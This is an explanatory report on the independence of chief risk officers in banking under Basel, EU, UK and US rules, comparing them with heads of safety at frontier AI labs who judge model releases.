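# Chief risk officer independence in banking compared with heads of safety at frontier AI labs

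## What a chief risk officer does and what independence means

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior executive who leads a bank's risk management function, whose staff measure how much the bank could lose and monitor whether it stays within its limits. The CRO does not run any of the businesses that take those risks. International standards, and in many countries binding rules, specify who the CRO reports to, who can dismiss them and who must be told of a dismissal. These requirements are meant to let the CRO tell other executives that they are taking too much risk without being dismissed for it.

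Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people with a comparable task. These employees judge whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, and either advise on its release or decide it. Their titles vary, so this report uses "head of safety" for the most senior person at a lab who has this work as a main job. Comparing the two posts depends on understanding what independence consists of, which is easiest to see at a bank.

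### How a bank earns money from risk

The IMF's introductory article *Banks* describes how a bank takes in deposits that savers can withdraw at short notice and turns them into longer-term loans. The bank charges borrowers more than it pays depositors and keeps the difference. It also earns fees and income from the securities it trades. By the IMF's figures, banks earn on average between 1 and 2 percent of their assets. At that rate, if a borrower repays nothing on a $1 million loan, the loss uses up a year's earnings on $50 million to $100 million of loans and securities.

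Losses also come late and in clusters. The Australian bank ANZ (2016) described the credit risk that matters as the one year in ten or twenty when a downturn or an upheaval in an important industry causes losses to bunch up. In the years between, a lender who takes too much risk looks much like a skilled one, because both report profits and may collect bonuses on them. By the time the bad year arrives, the reckless lender may work somewhere else, and even a scrupulous lender has spent years gathering evidence that the loans are sound.

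Lenders and traders usually know their own market better than anyone in the risk function does, which is the main argument for leaving most decisions with them.

### A request for a higher loss limit

Suppose that a desk at a bank trades corporate bonds. The bank lets it hold positions that would lose at most $50 million in a severe downturn, and the desk is using all of that limit. Its head asks for $120 million. The extra bonds would raise profit in an ordinary year from $10 million to $16 million. They would raise the loss in a bad year by a larger proportion, because the desk would struggle to sell so big a holding in a falling market. The desk head gets 5 percent of each year's profit as a bonus, and nothing in a year of losses. (All the figures are invented.)

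| | Limit of $50m | Limit of $120m |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in an ordinary year | $10m | $16m |
| Loss in a bad year | $50m | $120m |
| Bank's average yearly result, if one year in ten is bad | $4.0m | $2.4m |
| Bank's average yearly result, if one year in twenty is bad | $7.0m | $9.2m |
| Desk head's average bonus, if one year in ten is bad | $0.45m | $0.72m |
| Desk head's average bonus, if one year in twenty is bad | $0.475m | $0.76m |

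Whether the bank should agree to the higher limit depends on how often bad years occur. If they occur one year in ten, the higher limit costs the bank an average of $1.6 million a year, but if they occur one year in twenty, the bank gains an average of $2.2 million. It breaks even at about one bad year in thirteen, and a desk's trading record is rarely long enough to distinguish between these frequencies. The desk head's average bonus rises by 60 percent in either case, so the desk head has no financial reason to care which frequency is right and some reason to believe the lower one.

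The CRO thinks one in ten is closer. Unlike the desk head, the CRO can also see the rest of the bank's business. Many of the companies whose bonds the desk wants to buy also owe the bank money on loans, and the bank would take both losses in the same year, so the CRO refuses.

Most of the job is more routine than this. In Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012), Paul Reynolds, then CRO of the American bank Fifth Third, said he compiled data from across the company into a monthly report for the directors who oversee risk, and spoke to their chair about every two weeks. William Hartmann, then CRO of KeyCorp, said his task was to translate the directors' appetite for risk into a structure of controls. The desk's loss limit is one such control.

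The desk head now appeals to the chief executive, who leads the bank's management, the executives who run it from day to day. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and approves the bank's "risk appetite", the total amount of risk it is willing to take. Each desk's limit is a share of that total. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees of a few directors, including a risk committee that oversees risk management. Because executives may also be directors, regulators distinguish independent directors, who have no management duties and no other tie that would sway their judgement. Banks also have committees of executives, some with "risk" in their names, but these are part of management, so a CRO who appeals to one is appealing to colleagues.

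The chief executive may well want another $6 million this year. The outcome then depends on the CRO's terms of appointment.

### Why regulators took up the CRO's position after 2008

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, concluded in its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) that risk functions before the 2008 financial crisis had lacked the authority, stature and independence to win such arguments and hold back risk-taking. Boards often gave them little support. Many directors had little experience of finance and deferred to management, and many boards had no dedicated risk committee.

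The reviewers sent questionnaires to national regulators and to 36 banks and broker-dealers. Almost all of the firms reported that they now had an independent CRO with firm-wide responsibility. The reviewers also asked each firm's supervisor, the public authority that examines it, to rate the firm against a set of criteria, and the supervisors were less positive. They judged that 78 percent of firms met all the criteria for the board's responsibilities, a change that the Financial Stability Board considered comparatively easy to make. Only 53 percent met all the criteria for the risk management function, and the share was little more than a third among firms in emerging and developing economies.

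The reviewers did not compare losses at firms that met the criteria with losses at firms that fell short, so these ratings show how far the reform had spread but not whether it worked. They also compiled a list of sound practices, which no firm or regulator followed in full. The list breaks the CRO's independence into parts that a bank can grant or withhold separately.

### The parts of independence

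The reporting line is the chain of people who direct, appraise and can remove an employee. If the CRO in the example reports to the head of trading, the head of trading settles the dispute before it reaches the chief executive. If the CRO reports to the chief executive, the CRO and the head of trading argue as equals, but the chief executive can still order the CRO to give way. The Financial Stability Board therefore recommended two lines, one to the chief executive and another to the board or its risk committee. Most of the firms it surveyed had the line to the chief executive, but only a few required a direct line to the board.

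Direct access is the right to bring a matter to the board or its committee without going through the chief executive. With it, the CRO can tell the risk committee about the $120 million before the desk buys any bonds. The sound practices include periodic meetings between the CRO and the directors without executives present. Scheduling these meetings regularly matters because a CRO who had to request one would signal a dispute with the executives. Many firms told the reviewers that their CRO could "access" the board, but the reviewers could not establish how this worked in practice.

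Access does little for a CRO who expects to be dismissed for using it. A chief executive who loses an argument to the CRO can replace the CRO a few months later, and the successor will know why. The recommendation is therefore that the board or risk committee give "input or approval" when a bank appoints or dismisses a CRO, and that the bank make the change public. A chief executive can hear the directors' input and go ahead anyway, whereas requiring approval leaves the decision with the directors. Singapore's regulator already expected boards to approve a CRO's dismissal.

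Pay can also weaken a CRO's independence, though less visibly. A CRO whose bonus depends on trading profit gains from the same $6 million as the desk head. If the chief executive's opinion determines the CRO's bonus, or the chief executive sets the risk department's budget, the CRO has a reason to avoid challenging the chief executive. The Financial Stability Board wanted the risk committee to review and approve the CRO's performance, pay and budget. Only a few of the surveyed firms involved even the committee's chair in the CRO's appraisal.

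Dual-hatting means holding the risk post alongside another executive post. A CRO who is also chief financial officer may have to answer for a profit target that the larger bond position would help to reach. One person then weighs the risk against the profit privately, and no director can observe the conflict. The reviewers found a few such cases. They were less critical of CROs who also oversaw compliance or anti-money-laundering work, because those duties earn no revenue. In those cases they worried more about overwork than about divided loyalty.

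All of these protections depend on the CRO knowing the facts. If the desk puts its own bad-year loss at $45 million when the true figure is $120 million, the CRO will see no breach and have no reason to refuse. JPMorgan Chase had both a CRO and a risk committee in 2012 when its London-based chief investment office lost about $6 billion. According to Bank Director, Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told senators that the office had misinformed senior management, who then misinformed the committee. His account was convenient for senior management, but the weakness it describes was real. The London operation had its own risk officer and risk structure, and the people above relied on the information it gave them.

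The remaining part is the power to stop a decision. A CRO's refusal may bind the desk until someone more senior reverses it, or it may be advice that the desk can ignore. In the banks that the Financial Stability Board surveyed, the risk function monitored limits and reported breaches to more senior staff, who could approve exceptions, and the business had to explain itself. Some banks let a desk exceed its own limit as long as the whole bank stayed within its total, and others did not. A CRO in this system seldom makes the final decision, but can make sure that whoever overrules a refusal does so openly and has to answer for it. Even a true veto can be limited. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) mentions banks that let the CRO block a loan but not approve one, so that the CRO never has to criticise a loan that he or she had agreed to.

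### The three lines model

Regulators and auditors commonly describe this division of duties as three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) set out the current version of the model, which revises the older "three lines of defense". People in the first line, such as those on the bond desk, deliver the organisation's products and manage the risks that come with them. People in the second line, including the CRO, supply expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal auditors form the third line. They check the work of the other two and answer to the board. In the example, they might examine some months later whether the risk function had calculated the loss properly and whether reports of breaches had reached the directors, but they would offer no opinion on whether $120 million is a wise limit.

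The IIA places the CRO inside management and says that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The reasoning is that a CRO who refuses a limit has taken part in running the bank, and an auditor who did the same could no longer give an impartial opinion on the decision. The Financial Stability Board, however, observed that the reforms were bringing the governance of risk functions up to the standard long applied to internal audit, and it encouraged banks to ask whether the remaining differences were justified.

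These positions conflict less than they seem to. A board can protect a CRO's job and pay as firmly as the chief auditor's, but it cannot make the CRO an outsider to decisions the CRO helps make. A CRO's independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it can be strong in one respect and almost absent in another.

### The same conflict over a model release

The IIA intends its model for all organisations, and an AI lab fits it reasonably well in theory. The teams that train and sell models take the risks, the head of safety and their staff check them, and internal auditors, where a lab has any, check both. The lab's safety framework is the closest equivalent to a bank's risk appetite and limits. It is a published policy on how the lab assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or release a model. Such a policy typically names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a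 biological weapon, and describes how the lab will test for them and what safeguards a model that has them would need.

A lab might plan to release a model on the first of next month. The tests leave it unclear whether the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, so the head of safety asks for six more weeks. The head of product replies that a competitor will get there first, and appeals to the chief executive. The incentives resemble those at the bond desk. Revenue from the release would begin at once, while the harm is improbable and might take a long time to appear. Every earlier release that ended well makes the next one look safer than it may be. The head of safety may own shares in the lab, which would gain value from a prompt launch, or may also lead some of the research that produced the model, the kind of dual-hatting that most worried the bank reviewers.

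Banks and AI labs also differ in who bears the harm. A bank's trading losses fall first on the bank and its shareholders, so even a greedy chief executive has some reason to listen to the CRO. A catastrophe that a model helped to cause would fall mostly on people outside the lab, which strengthens the case for protecting whoever speaks up about it. But a head of safety's judgement is harder to check. The bank's dispute was about a quantity, past downturns gave both sides evidence, and the board could look back after some years and see whether its CRO had been too cautious. A head of safety has test results and expert judgement, but no comparable record of past catastrophes to set them against. Directors would find it hard to tell a well-founded refusal from an overcautious one, which is a reason to hesitate before making one person's refusal final.

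## The Basel Committee's principles and how the EU and UK made them binding

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on common policies, gives the fullest international account of what a CRO's independence should involve. The committee is best known for its standards on capital, the bank's own money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It has no legal power over any bank or country, but its members commit to putting the capital standards into their national rules. Its principles on corporate governance are guidelines, which members are less strongly expected to adopt.

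The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision leaves each country to apply these principles "as the national authorities see fit". It accepts that some countries would have to change their laws to follow a principle and that others would have to modify the principle slightly. It also expects less of small, simple banks than of large ones. A bank that ignores the principles therefore breaks no law unless its country has adopted them, though its supervisor may measure it against them. *Basel Committee 2015 Corporate Governance Principles* (2015), by the law firm Debevoise, advised banks to compare their practices with the principles because American agencies probably regarded them as best practice.

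The committee's wording fits the document's status as guidance, with "should" in almost every sentence about the CRO. The current paragraphs on the role use "must" only once, to say that the CRO must have access to all necessary information, and there it adds emphasis but no legal force.

### How the committee revised its 2010 principles

The Basel Committee issued an earlier set of principles in October 2010. It published a revised draft for comment in October 2014 and adopted the final version, *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), the following July. The Financial Stability Board's review came out between the 2010 and 2015 versions. In January 2026 the committee gathered its guidelines into one collection and edited the wording again.

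Most of the revision concerned directors. The committee expanded its guidance on how boards oversee risk management, and it asked directors to give the job enough time and to keep up with developments in banking. The revisions to the CRO's position often changed only a few words.

| | October 2010 | Draft of October 2014 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | May run to the chief executive or another senior manager, but the CRO should also report to the board and its risk committee | "May vary", but the CRO should report to the board or its risk committee | The CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee |
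| Dual-hatting | "Generally" none, at least in large banks | None "in principle" | None "in principle" |
| Who should approve a removal | The board, beforehand | The board or its risk committee | The board or its risk committee |
| Public disclosure of a removal | "Generally" | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for a removal | The bank should discuss them with its supervisor | Same | Same |
| Who should approve the CRO's pay and budget | Nobody named | The board or its risk committee | The board or its risk committee |

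Under the 2010 wording, a CRO could report to the chief financial officer, provided the CRO also reported to the board. The committee now describes only a reporting line to the board or its risk committee, though it does not forbid an additional one to the chief executive.

The clearest gain is in pay and budget. In 2010 the Basel Committee asked only that banks pay CROs enough to attract and keep qualified people and give the risk function adequate resources. A chief executive could meet both requests and still personally decide the CRO's bonus.

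The removal clause became stricter in some respects and looser in others. The committee deleted "generally" from the sentence on public disclosure, so a bank can no longer treat non-disclosure as an ordinary exception. It also extended the board's approval from removals to appointments and "other changes" to the post. But the 2010 clause called for the "prior approval of the board", while the 2014 draft of the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* dropped "prior" and let a risk committee give the approval in place of the full board. Most people would expect approval to come before the act anyway, so the omission may matter little unless a chief executive agrees a departure privately with the CRO and then asks the directors to ratify it, because by then they have little left to decide.

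### What Principle 6 asks of a bank

Under Principle 6, on risk management, a bank should have an effective independent risk function, led by a CRO, with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board". The paragraphs that follow partly define each of these terms.

The risk function's tasks include identifying and measuring risks, monitoring limits and setting up early warnings of breaches. The function should influence decisions that would create a material risk and challenge them when necessary, but the committee does not ask banks to let it block them. In the bond-desk example, a bank would meet this standard if the chief executive listened to the CRO's objection to the $120 million limit and the desk still got the limit, as long as the total stayed within the board-approved risk appetite.

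Risk staff may work closely with a business, but they should take no part in earning revenue. They should also have access to every business line that could produce a material risk, including those in subsidiaries. In 2010 the committee had gone further and warned banks not to isolate risk managers "geographically or otherwise" so much that they no longer understood the business.

The committee asks for the risk function to have enough staff who know the markets and products they are judging. Traders who move into the risk function bring that knowledge, and some banks encourage or require such moves. The committee sees benefits in this, but it now adds that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run or decisions they helped make. Otherwise, a former head of the bond desk could review positions that he or she had bought.

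Large, complex and internationally active banks should have a CRO, and so should other banks whose risks or local rules call for one. An officer with another title counts as a CRO if the post meets the same requirements, including those on independence. A banking group should have a group CRO as well as risk officers in its subsidiaries.

Besides measuring risk, the CRO supports the board in overseeing the development of the bank's risk appetite, turns that appetite into limits, and takes part in decisions on strategy, capital, new products and pay design. This involves the CRO while plans are still easy to change, but it also exposes the CRO to the conflict that the veto-only arrangement for loans is meant to avoid.

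#### Distinct duties and dual-hatting

The CRO should have duties distinct from those of other executives and should not manage, or have financial responsibility for, any business line or revenue-earning function. The committee says the CRO should also not serve as chief operating officer, chief financial officer, chief auditor or in any other senior management job. Holding two posts can do harm even when neither earns money. A chief auditor who was also CRO, for example, would be inspecting his or her own work.

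The words "in principle" allow for exceptions, which a footnote describes. Where dual-hatting is unavoidable, for instance at a small bank that cannot afford two executives, the two roles should be compatible and should not weaken the bank's checks and balances. The committee gives the example of a CRO who also leads on one particular area of risk. The equivalent 2010 footnote covered cases where dual-hatting "does occur", so a bank did not have to show that it had no alternative. Under the current wording, a large bank would struggle to claim the exception because it can plainly pay for a separate CRO.

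#### Access and private meetings

The Basel Committee wants the CRO to have unrestricted access to the board or its risk committee and to interact with them regularly. The CRO should also be able to meet them without executive directors present.

The 2010 text gave non-executive directors the right to hold such meetings. The later wording gives the ability to the CRO, who is more likely to know when one is needed. Directors who haven't heard about a problem on the bond desk have no reason to ask for a private conversation about it. The later text also makes two smaller changes. It drops the request that banks adequately document the CRO's dealings with the board, which would have given supervisors a record to review after a failure. It also excludes only executives who are directors from the private meetings, whereas the 2010 text excluded all senior management, so a chief financial officer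 without a board seat could now attend without the bank breaching the literal wording.

### Removal, pay and budget

Suppose the chief executive in the bond-desk example decides to replace the CRO who refused the higher limit. Under the principles, the chief executive should get approval from the board or its risk committee. It makes some difference which of them votes, because a risk committee should have an independent chair and a majority of independent members, while a full board may include the chief executive and other executives in countries that allow it. The chief executive could then vote on the CRO's removal unless the bank's conflict-of-interest policy required an abstention.

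Without the phrase "other changes to the CRO position", a chief executive could get around the clause by keeping the CRO in post but giving them a second job, or by placing the risk function under another executive. These changes could damage the CRO's independence as badly as a dismissal, and they too should go to the directors.

Under the Basel Committee's principles, a bank that removes its CRO should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The bank need not publish the reasons, which is sensible because a published reason would probably be a sentence that both sides' lawyers had agreed on, while a supervisor can question the bank in confidence, talk to the former CRO and inspect the records of the dispute. But the committee sets no deadline for the disclosure or the discussion, so a bank could wait until the CRO has left before talking to its supervisor.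 The committee also gives the supervisor no power to prevent the removal.

These protections are weakest when a CRO resigns under pressure. A chief executive who wants to avoid a vote can tell the CRO that the relationship is over and offer generous terms for leaving quietly. The departure is arguably a "change" that the directors should approve. But disclosure and the discussion with the supervisor apply only when the bank has "removed" the CRO, and a bank could argue that someone who signed a resignation letter was not removed. The 2010 wording covered removal "for any reason", which supported a slightly wider reading.

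The risk committee or the board should "review and approve" the CRO's performance, pay and budget. Performance matters because a poor appraisal is usually the first step towards a lower bonus or dismissal. Oversight of the budget protects the CRO from the less obvious pressure of keeping the job but losing the staff who check the bond desk's figures.

*Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary by the Financial Stability Institute, which trains supervisors, reduces Principle 6 to one paragraph. It keeps the board's approval of the chief risk officer's appointment and dismissal but omits the provisions on disclosing a dismissal, discussing it with the supervisor, and approving the officer's pay and budget. A hurried reader might conclude that the board's vote is the only protection.

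### What banks objected to in the consultation

Banks' trade associations answered the draft in January 2015. They mostly complained that the committee was giving directors work that belonged to managers. The Clearing House, in *TCH Provides Recommendations to Basel Committee* (2015), asked for a clearer division between the board's oversight and management's running of the bank. The International Banking Federation, in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2015), supported an independent risk function under a CRO but doubted that a board could "monitor" the bank's adherence to its risk limits. The federation argued that monitoring implied continuous work and that directors who attempted it might disrupt the CRO's job.

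The committee largely accepted this point. Directors now "oversee" adherence to the limits, which, according to a footnote, includes being satisfied with it. This is still a demanding test, because directors have to examine adherence before they can be satisfied with it.

Andrés Portilla made similar requests for the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms. His letter is dated January 2014, evidently a slip for 2015, since it answers a draft of October 2014. Portilla (2014), in *Guidelines BCBS Corporate Governance Principles for Banks, Consultative Document*, objected to a phrase that seemed to have the board itself implementing the risk governance framework. In the final text, the Basel Committee's *Principle 6* (2015), the risk function develops and implements the framework, and the board reviews and approves it. The committee rejected other suggestions.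 Portilla thought that describing the risk function as "identifying" risks, a task he evidently associated with the business, would confuse the three lines, but the committee kept the word. He also wanted to delete the footnote about moving staff between business and risk roles, because supervisors might treat it as an instruction. The committee kept the footnote, and its present version includes the warning about conflicts of interest.

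Randle (2015), writing for the Canadian Bankers Association in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, asked the Basel Committee to require a subsidiary to have its own risk officer only if the subsidiary was complex enough. The committee did not change its wording, but it makes a general allowance for size and complexity, so a supervisor could still agree with Randle.

The British Bankers' Association (2015) raised the objections that bore most directly on the CRO's independence. The draft allowed boards to select the heads of control functions, which include risk, compliance and internal audit. The association feared that this would undermine a chief executive's ability to choose a team, and proposed that the chief executive always keep the right to select and that the board only "review" the appointments. Not all bankers agreed. Portilla asked the committee to clarify that the board's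 duty to select senior managers applied to posts "such as CEO or CRO", which treats the CRO as one of the few executives directors should choose.

The British position has some merit. A chief executive who must work with a CRO they distrust may exclude that person from the informal discussions where many of the real decisions are made, and rules on access to the board won't fix that. But a chief executive who alone chooses the CRO can appoint someone agreeable, so the rules on removal will never be used. The committee decided that management can find the candidate, but the board should approve the selection of the heads of control functions.

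The association was less protective of the chief executive's power to choose the head of internal audit. It proposed that the chief auditor report primarily to the board or its audit committee, which would also handle the auditor's selection, performance and dismissal. The bankers evidently saw the auditor as the board's employee and the CRO as a member of the management team, much as the Institute of Internal Auditors does.

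The association also complained that the draft appeared to give the risk committee responsibility for the CRO's pay, which it called a contradiction because banks already had compensation committees, groups of directors who oversee pay. The Basel Committee kept the provision. Directors on a risk committee see the CRO's work at first hand and can recognise when an unpopular refusal was good work, but they may know little about what other executives earn.

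None of these letters objected to the provisions that the board should approve a dismissal, that the dismissal should be disclosed publicly, and that the bank should discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Portilla did oppose public disclosure of directors' conflicts of interest, so his association was willing to object to disclosure rules. The letters may not have contested the dismissal provisions because similar ones had existed since 2010 and banks were used to them, or because a provision that says only "should" is easy to accept. According to Debevoise, the final version was largely consistent with the draft.

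### From "should" to "must"

Of the countries that made the removal clause binding, Bahrain followed the Basel text most literally. In July 2018 its central bank, the CBB, added a rule to its handbook for conventional banks that repeats the text almost word for word, with "must" in place of "should". Under the CBB's *HC-6.6.13* (2018), the board or its risk or audit committee must approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal, and the bank must disclose a removal "for any reason" and discuss the reasons with the CBB. The rule gives the board's remuneration committee oversight of the CRO's performance, pay and budget, which is roughly what the British bankers had wanted.

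The CBB's *HC-6.6.4* (2018) also forbids dual-hatting at all conventional banks, without the Basel footnote's exception for small ones. The CRO reports to the board or a board committee and "administratively" to the chief executive. That word usually refers to everyday matters such as leave and expenses, so the chief executive handles those but does not evaluate the CRO's performance.

### The European Union's rule on removal

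The European Union adopted its Capital Requirements Directive in 2013, before the Basel Committee had finished revising its principles. The directive's wording resembles the committee's 2010 text, including the word "prior". National governments must write a directive into their own law, which banks must then obey.

Under Article 76 of the directive, a bank may not remove the head of its risk management function without the prior approval of "the management body in its supervisory function". This phrase covers different board structures. German banks have one board of executives and another that supervises them, and the supervisory board must approve the removal. In a bank with a single board, the phrase refers to the directors in their role as overseers of management, in practice the non-executives. A chief executive who wants to dismiss a CRO therefore should not have a vote on it. The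 Basel principles leave this point to each country and bank.

The same article gives the head of risk direct access to the supervising directors, and the risk function must be able to report to and warn them independently of senior management. The head of risk must be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the function. If a bank's size and activities do not justify a separate appointment, another senior person may do the job, provided there is no conflict of interest.

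Article 76 is narrower than the Basel clause in other respects. It protects the head of risk from removal but does not require the supervising directors to approve the appointment. It also does not require the bank to announce a removal or explain it to the supervisor. Under a separate article, the remuneration committee directly oversees senior risk officers' pay, or the supervising directors do if the bank has no such committee.

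Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that promotes consistent supervision of banks, fill some of these gaps. Its guidelines on internal governance apply to banks with one board or two and do not change national company law. Under the 2021 edition, significant banks should promptly inform their supervisor, and give the main reasons, when the directors have approved the removal of a head of risk. The guidelines are not law, but banks must make every effort to follow them, and a national supervisor that does not intend to comply has to explain why.

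The EBA also lets banks choose whether to give their head of risk a veto over loans. It wants banks that do so to consider extending the veto to other risk staff, so that someone can use it at every level of lending decisions below the board. These banks should also specify what the veto covers, how lending staff can appeal against it and how the board becomes involved.

#### The 2024 revision

In 2024 the EU amended the directive to extend the ban on removal without prior approval from the head of risk to the heads of all internal control functions, including compliance and internal audit. A smaller bank may still combine the risk and compliance posts with other duties under certain conditions, but it may not combine internal audit with any other business or control function. Banks must also check that the people in these posts have the necessary reputation, knowledge and experience.

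A further provision requires banks to have an individual statement of duties for each senior manager and head of a control function, and to keep a map of reporting lines and lines of responsibility. A supervisor can ask for these documents to check whom the CRO reported to on a given date. Without them, a bank could describe the arrangement after a failure in whatever way suited it.

Member states had to write the new directive into national law by 10 January 2026 and apply most of it from the following day. If a government is late, heads of compliance and chief auditors may have to wait for the new protection. The delay matters less for CROs, because national laws based on the 2013 directive already require prior approval of a CRO's removal.

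### The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime

The United Kingdom was an EU member when the 2013 directive took effect. Its regulators put the rule on prior approval into their own rulebooks, and it stayed in force after the country left the EU. In March 2016 they added the Senior Managers Regime, a different kind of control that applies to the individual who holds the post.

Under the regime, the bank's CRO performs the "Chief Risk function" (SMF4), which carries overall responsibility for managing the bank's risk controls, including how it sets and manages its exposures. Before anyone takes the post permanently, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, must approve them with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers and markets. The bank submits the candidate's record and a statement of their responsibilities,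 and the regulators judge whether the candidate is fit and proper for the role. They may interview the candidate, and they can refuse approval or attach conditions to it.

This gives the regulators a power over appointments that neither the Basel principles nor Article 76 provides. Their power over departures is much weaker. The bank must notify them when a CRO leaves and give the reason, with more detail if the departure involved a dismissal, a suspension or concerns about the person's fitness. But a British board that has approved the removal of its CRO can carry it out without the regulators' permission, even if they think it is a mistake.

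In practice, the appointment rule makes an unjustified removal more awkward. A bank that dismisses its CRO must ask regulators to approve a successor shortly after explaining to them why the post is vacant. The regulators can question the candidate about the dispute and make clear what they expect. The bank must also take reasonable steps to give the successor all the information he or she could reasonably expect to have on arrival. If the dispute was over the bond desk's limit, the new CRO should learn of it from the handover.

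The regime also makes a named director answerable for the CRO's independence. Banks must assign certain responsibilities to individual senior managers, including safeguarding the independence of the risk function and overseeing its performance. The regulators expect a non-executive, typically the chair of the risk committee, to hold this responsibility. If the chief executive forces out a CRO and the chair of the risk committee does nothing, the regulators can take action against the chair personally. This part of the regime is meant to stop a board from spreading the blame for such a failure among a dozen people.

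The CRO carries personal liability too. The regulators can fine or ban a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This liability may strengthen a CRO's resolve, since giving way to the chief executive could end the CRO's career. It may also make a CRO say no too often, because the regulators are unlikely to punish anybody for profits the bank did not make.

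In July 2025 the British authorities proposed to loosen the regime. A bank that unexpectedly lost a senior manager could already have someone cover the post for up to 12 weeks without approval. The two regulators proposed letting the stand-in stay until they decided on the bank's application, as long as the bank applied within the 12 weeks. The Treasury proposed to cut the time limit for those decisions from three months to two, and to let the regulators reduce the number of roles that need approval in advance. This last proposal would affect CROs only if the regulators removed the chief risk role from those needing advance approval. A bank could then appoint a new CRO before telling the regulators, and their questions about why the previous one left would have much less influence.

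## The United States rules for large banks

No American regulator has adopted the full Basel provision on removing a CRO. Several federal agencies supervise banks, and the agency whose CRO rule has the strongest legal force did the least to protect CROs from dismissal.

Most large American banks belong to a holding company, a parent company that may also own a securities firm or other financial businesses. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, supervises the holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which operate under a federal charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many of the banks with state charters. A banking group may therefore have to follow the Fed's rules at the parent company and the OCC's at its main bank, and it may well employ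 one CRO for both.

### Regulation YY and its origin in the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Section 165 instructs the Fed to set stricter capital, liquidity and risk management standards for the largest holding companies, and to require risk committees at large publicly traded ones, with at least one member who has experience managing risk at large, complex firms. The Act does not mention chief risk officers. The Fed added the requirement to have one in 2014, when it issued its "enhanced prudential standards" as Regulation YY.

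In 2018 Congress decided that the original thresholds covered too many mid-sized banks. It raised the asset threshold for a mandatory risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. It raised the threshold for most of the other standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply them to companies with $100 billion or more. The Fed rewrote the regulation in 2019 and kept the CRO requirement at $50 billion.

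The requirement now appears in two sections of the Federal Reserve's rules. *Risk committee requirement for bank holding companies* (section 252.22) applies to companies with at least $50 billion but less than $100 billion in assets. *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (section 252.33) applies to those with $100 billion or more. The two sections are almost identical, except that the larger company's risk committee must also oversee liquidity risk, the danger of running out of cash when depositors withdraw their money. A company that grows past $50 billion has about two years to comply, and one that passes $100 billion has about one year to meet the stricter section. A company that shrinks remains subject to a section until it has stayed below the threshold for four quarters in a row.

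#### The risk committee

The committee must have a written charter approved by the full board. Overseeing risk management must be its "sole and exclusive function", so a company cannot give the job to its audit committee. The committee must meet and receive a report from the CRO at least once a quarter, and it must keep full records of its decisions.

The Fed requires the risk committee to be an "independent committee of the board", but only its chair has to be an independent director. The chair must meet the stock exchange's test of independence, may not have worked for the company in the past three years, and may not be an immediate family member of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. One member, who can be the chair, must have experience with risk at large financial firms. Neither section bars executives from the remaining seats. A chief executive who is also a director could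 therefore sit on the committee that hears the CRO's complaints, although examiners would probably ask the company to justify this.

#### The CRO's duties and pay

The CRO must have the same kind of experience as the committee's expert. He or she oversees the setting of risk limits across the company, checks compliance with them, and monitors and tests the company's risk controls. The CRO must also report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee, and resolve the weaknesses "in a timely manner".

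These duties don't include a veto, and they don't explicitly bar the CRO from holding a second post. But the company must have processes that ensure the risk function's independence, so an examiner could object to a CRO who also ran the bond desk. The Basel principles leave less room for dispute because they name the posts a CRO should not hold.

The Federal Reserve requires the CRO's compensation and other incentives to be "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of the company's risks. A bonus based on the bond desk's profit would almost certainly fail this test. It is less clear whether shares in the company would fail, because the $120 million limit might raise their price for several years before the bad year arrived. The Fed also doesn't specify who decides the amount, so a chief executive could personally set the CRO's bonus as long as the formula looked objective.

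#### Why the CRO has two reporting lines

The CRO "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". A holding company that placed its CRO under the chief financial officer, as the 2010 Basel text allowed, would breach the regulation.

Neither section gives a reason for requiring both reporting lines, but the CRO's duties suggest one. A CRO who must resolve weaknesses on time needs staff, money for computer systems and the cooperation of people who run profitable businesses. The chief executive can order all of this within days, whereas a committee of part-time directors might not meet again for weeks. Reporting to the chief executive also brings the CRO into discussions of new products and acquisitions before the company commits to them.

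Reporting to the committee lets the CRO pass on information that the chief executive might prefer to withhold, including information about the chief executive. If the CRO reported only to the chief executive, the directors would hear only one side of a dispute. But if the CRO reported only to the directors, the other executives might leave the CRO out of informal discussions.

It is unclear how much authority the second reporting line gives the committee. The Fed describes the CRO's quarterly reports as made under this clause, so "report directly" covers at least delivering information, but it may mean no more than that. Nothing else in either section lets the committee appraise the CRO, set the CRO's pay or decide whether the CRO keeps the job, as a boss normally can.

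The clause also has a gap in the bond-desk example. The CRO must tell the committee about weaknesses in risk management and emerging risks. If the chief executive approves the $120 million limit through the proper procedure, and the bank stays within its overall risk appetite, the decision is arguably neither a weakness in risk management nor an emerging risk. The CRO may still tell the committee, but a cautious one could find reasons not to.

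#### Whether the Fed requires a vote on dismissal

Regulation YY has the CRO report to a board committee, but neither section 252.22 nor section 252.33 requires the board or its committee to approve the CRO's dismissal. Neither section requires the company to announce a dismissal or explain it to the Fed. The company must "appoint" a CRO, so it cannot abolish the post, but neither section sets a deadline for filling a vacancy. Silicon Valley Bank's parent went without a CRO for several months in 2022.

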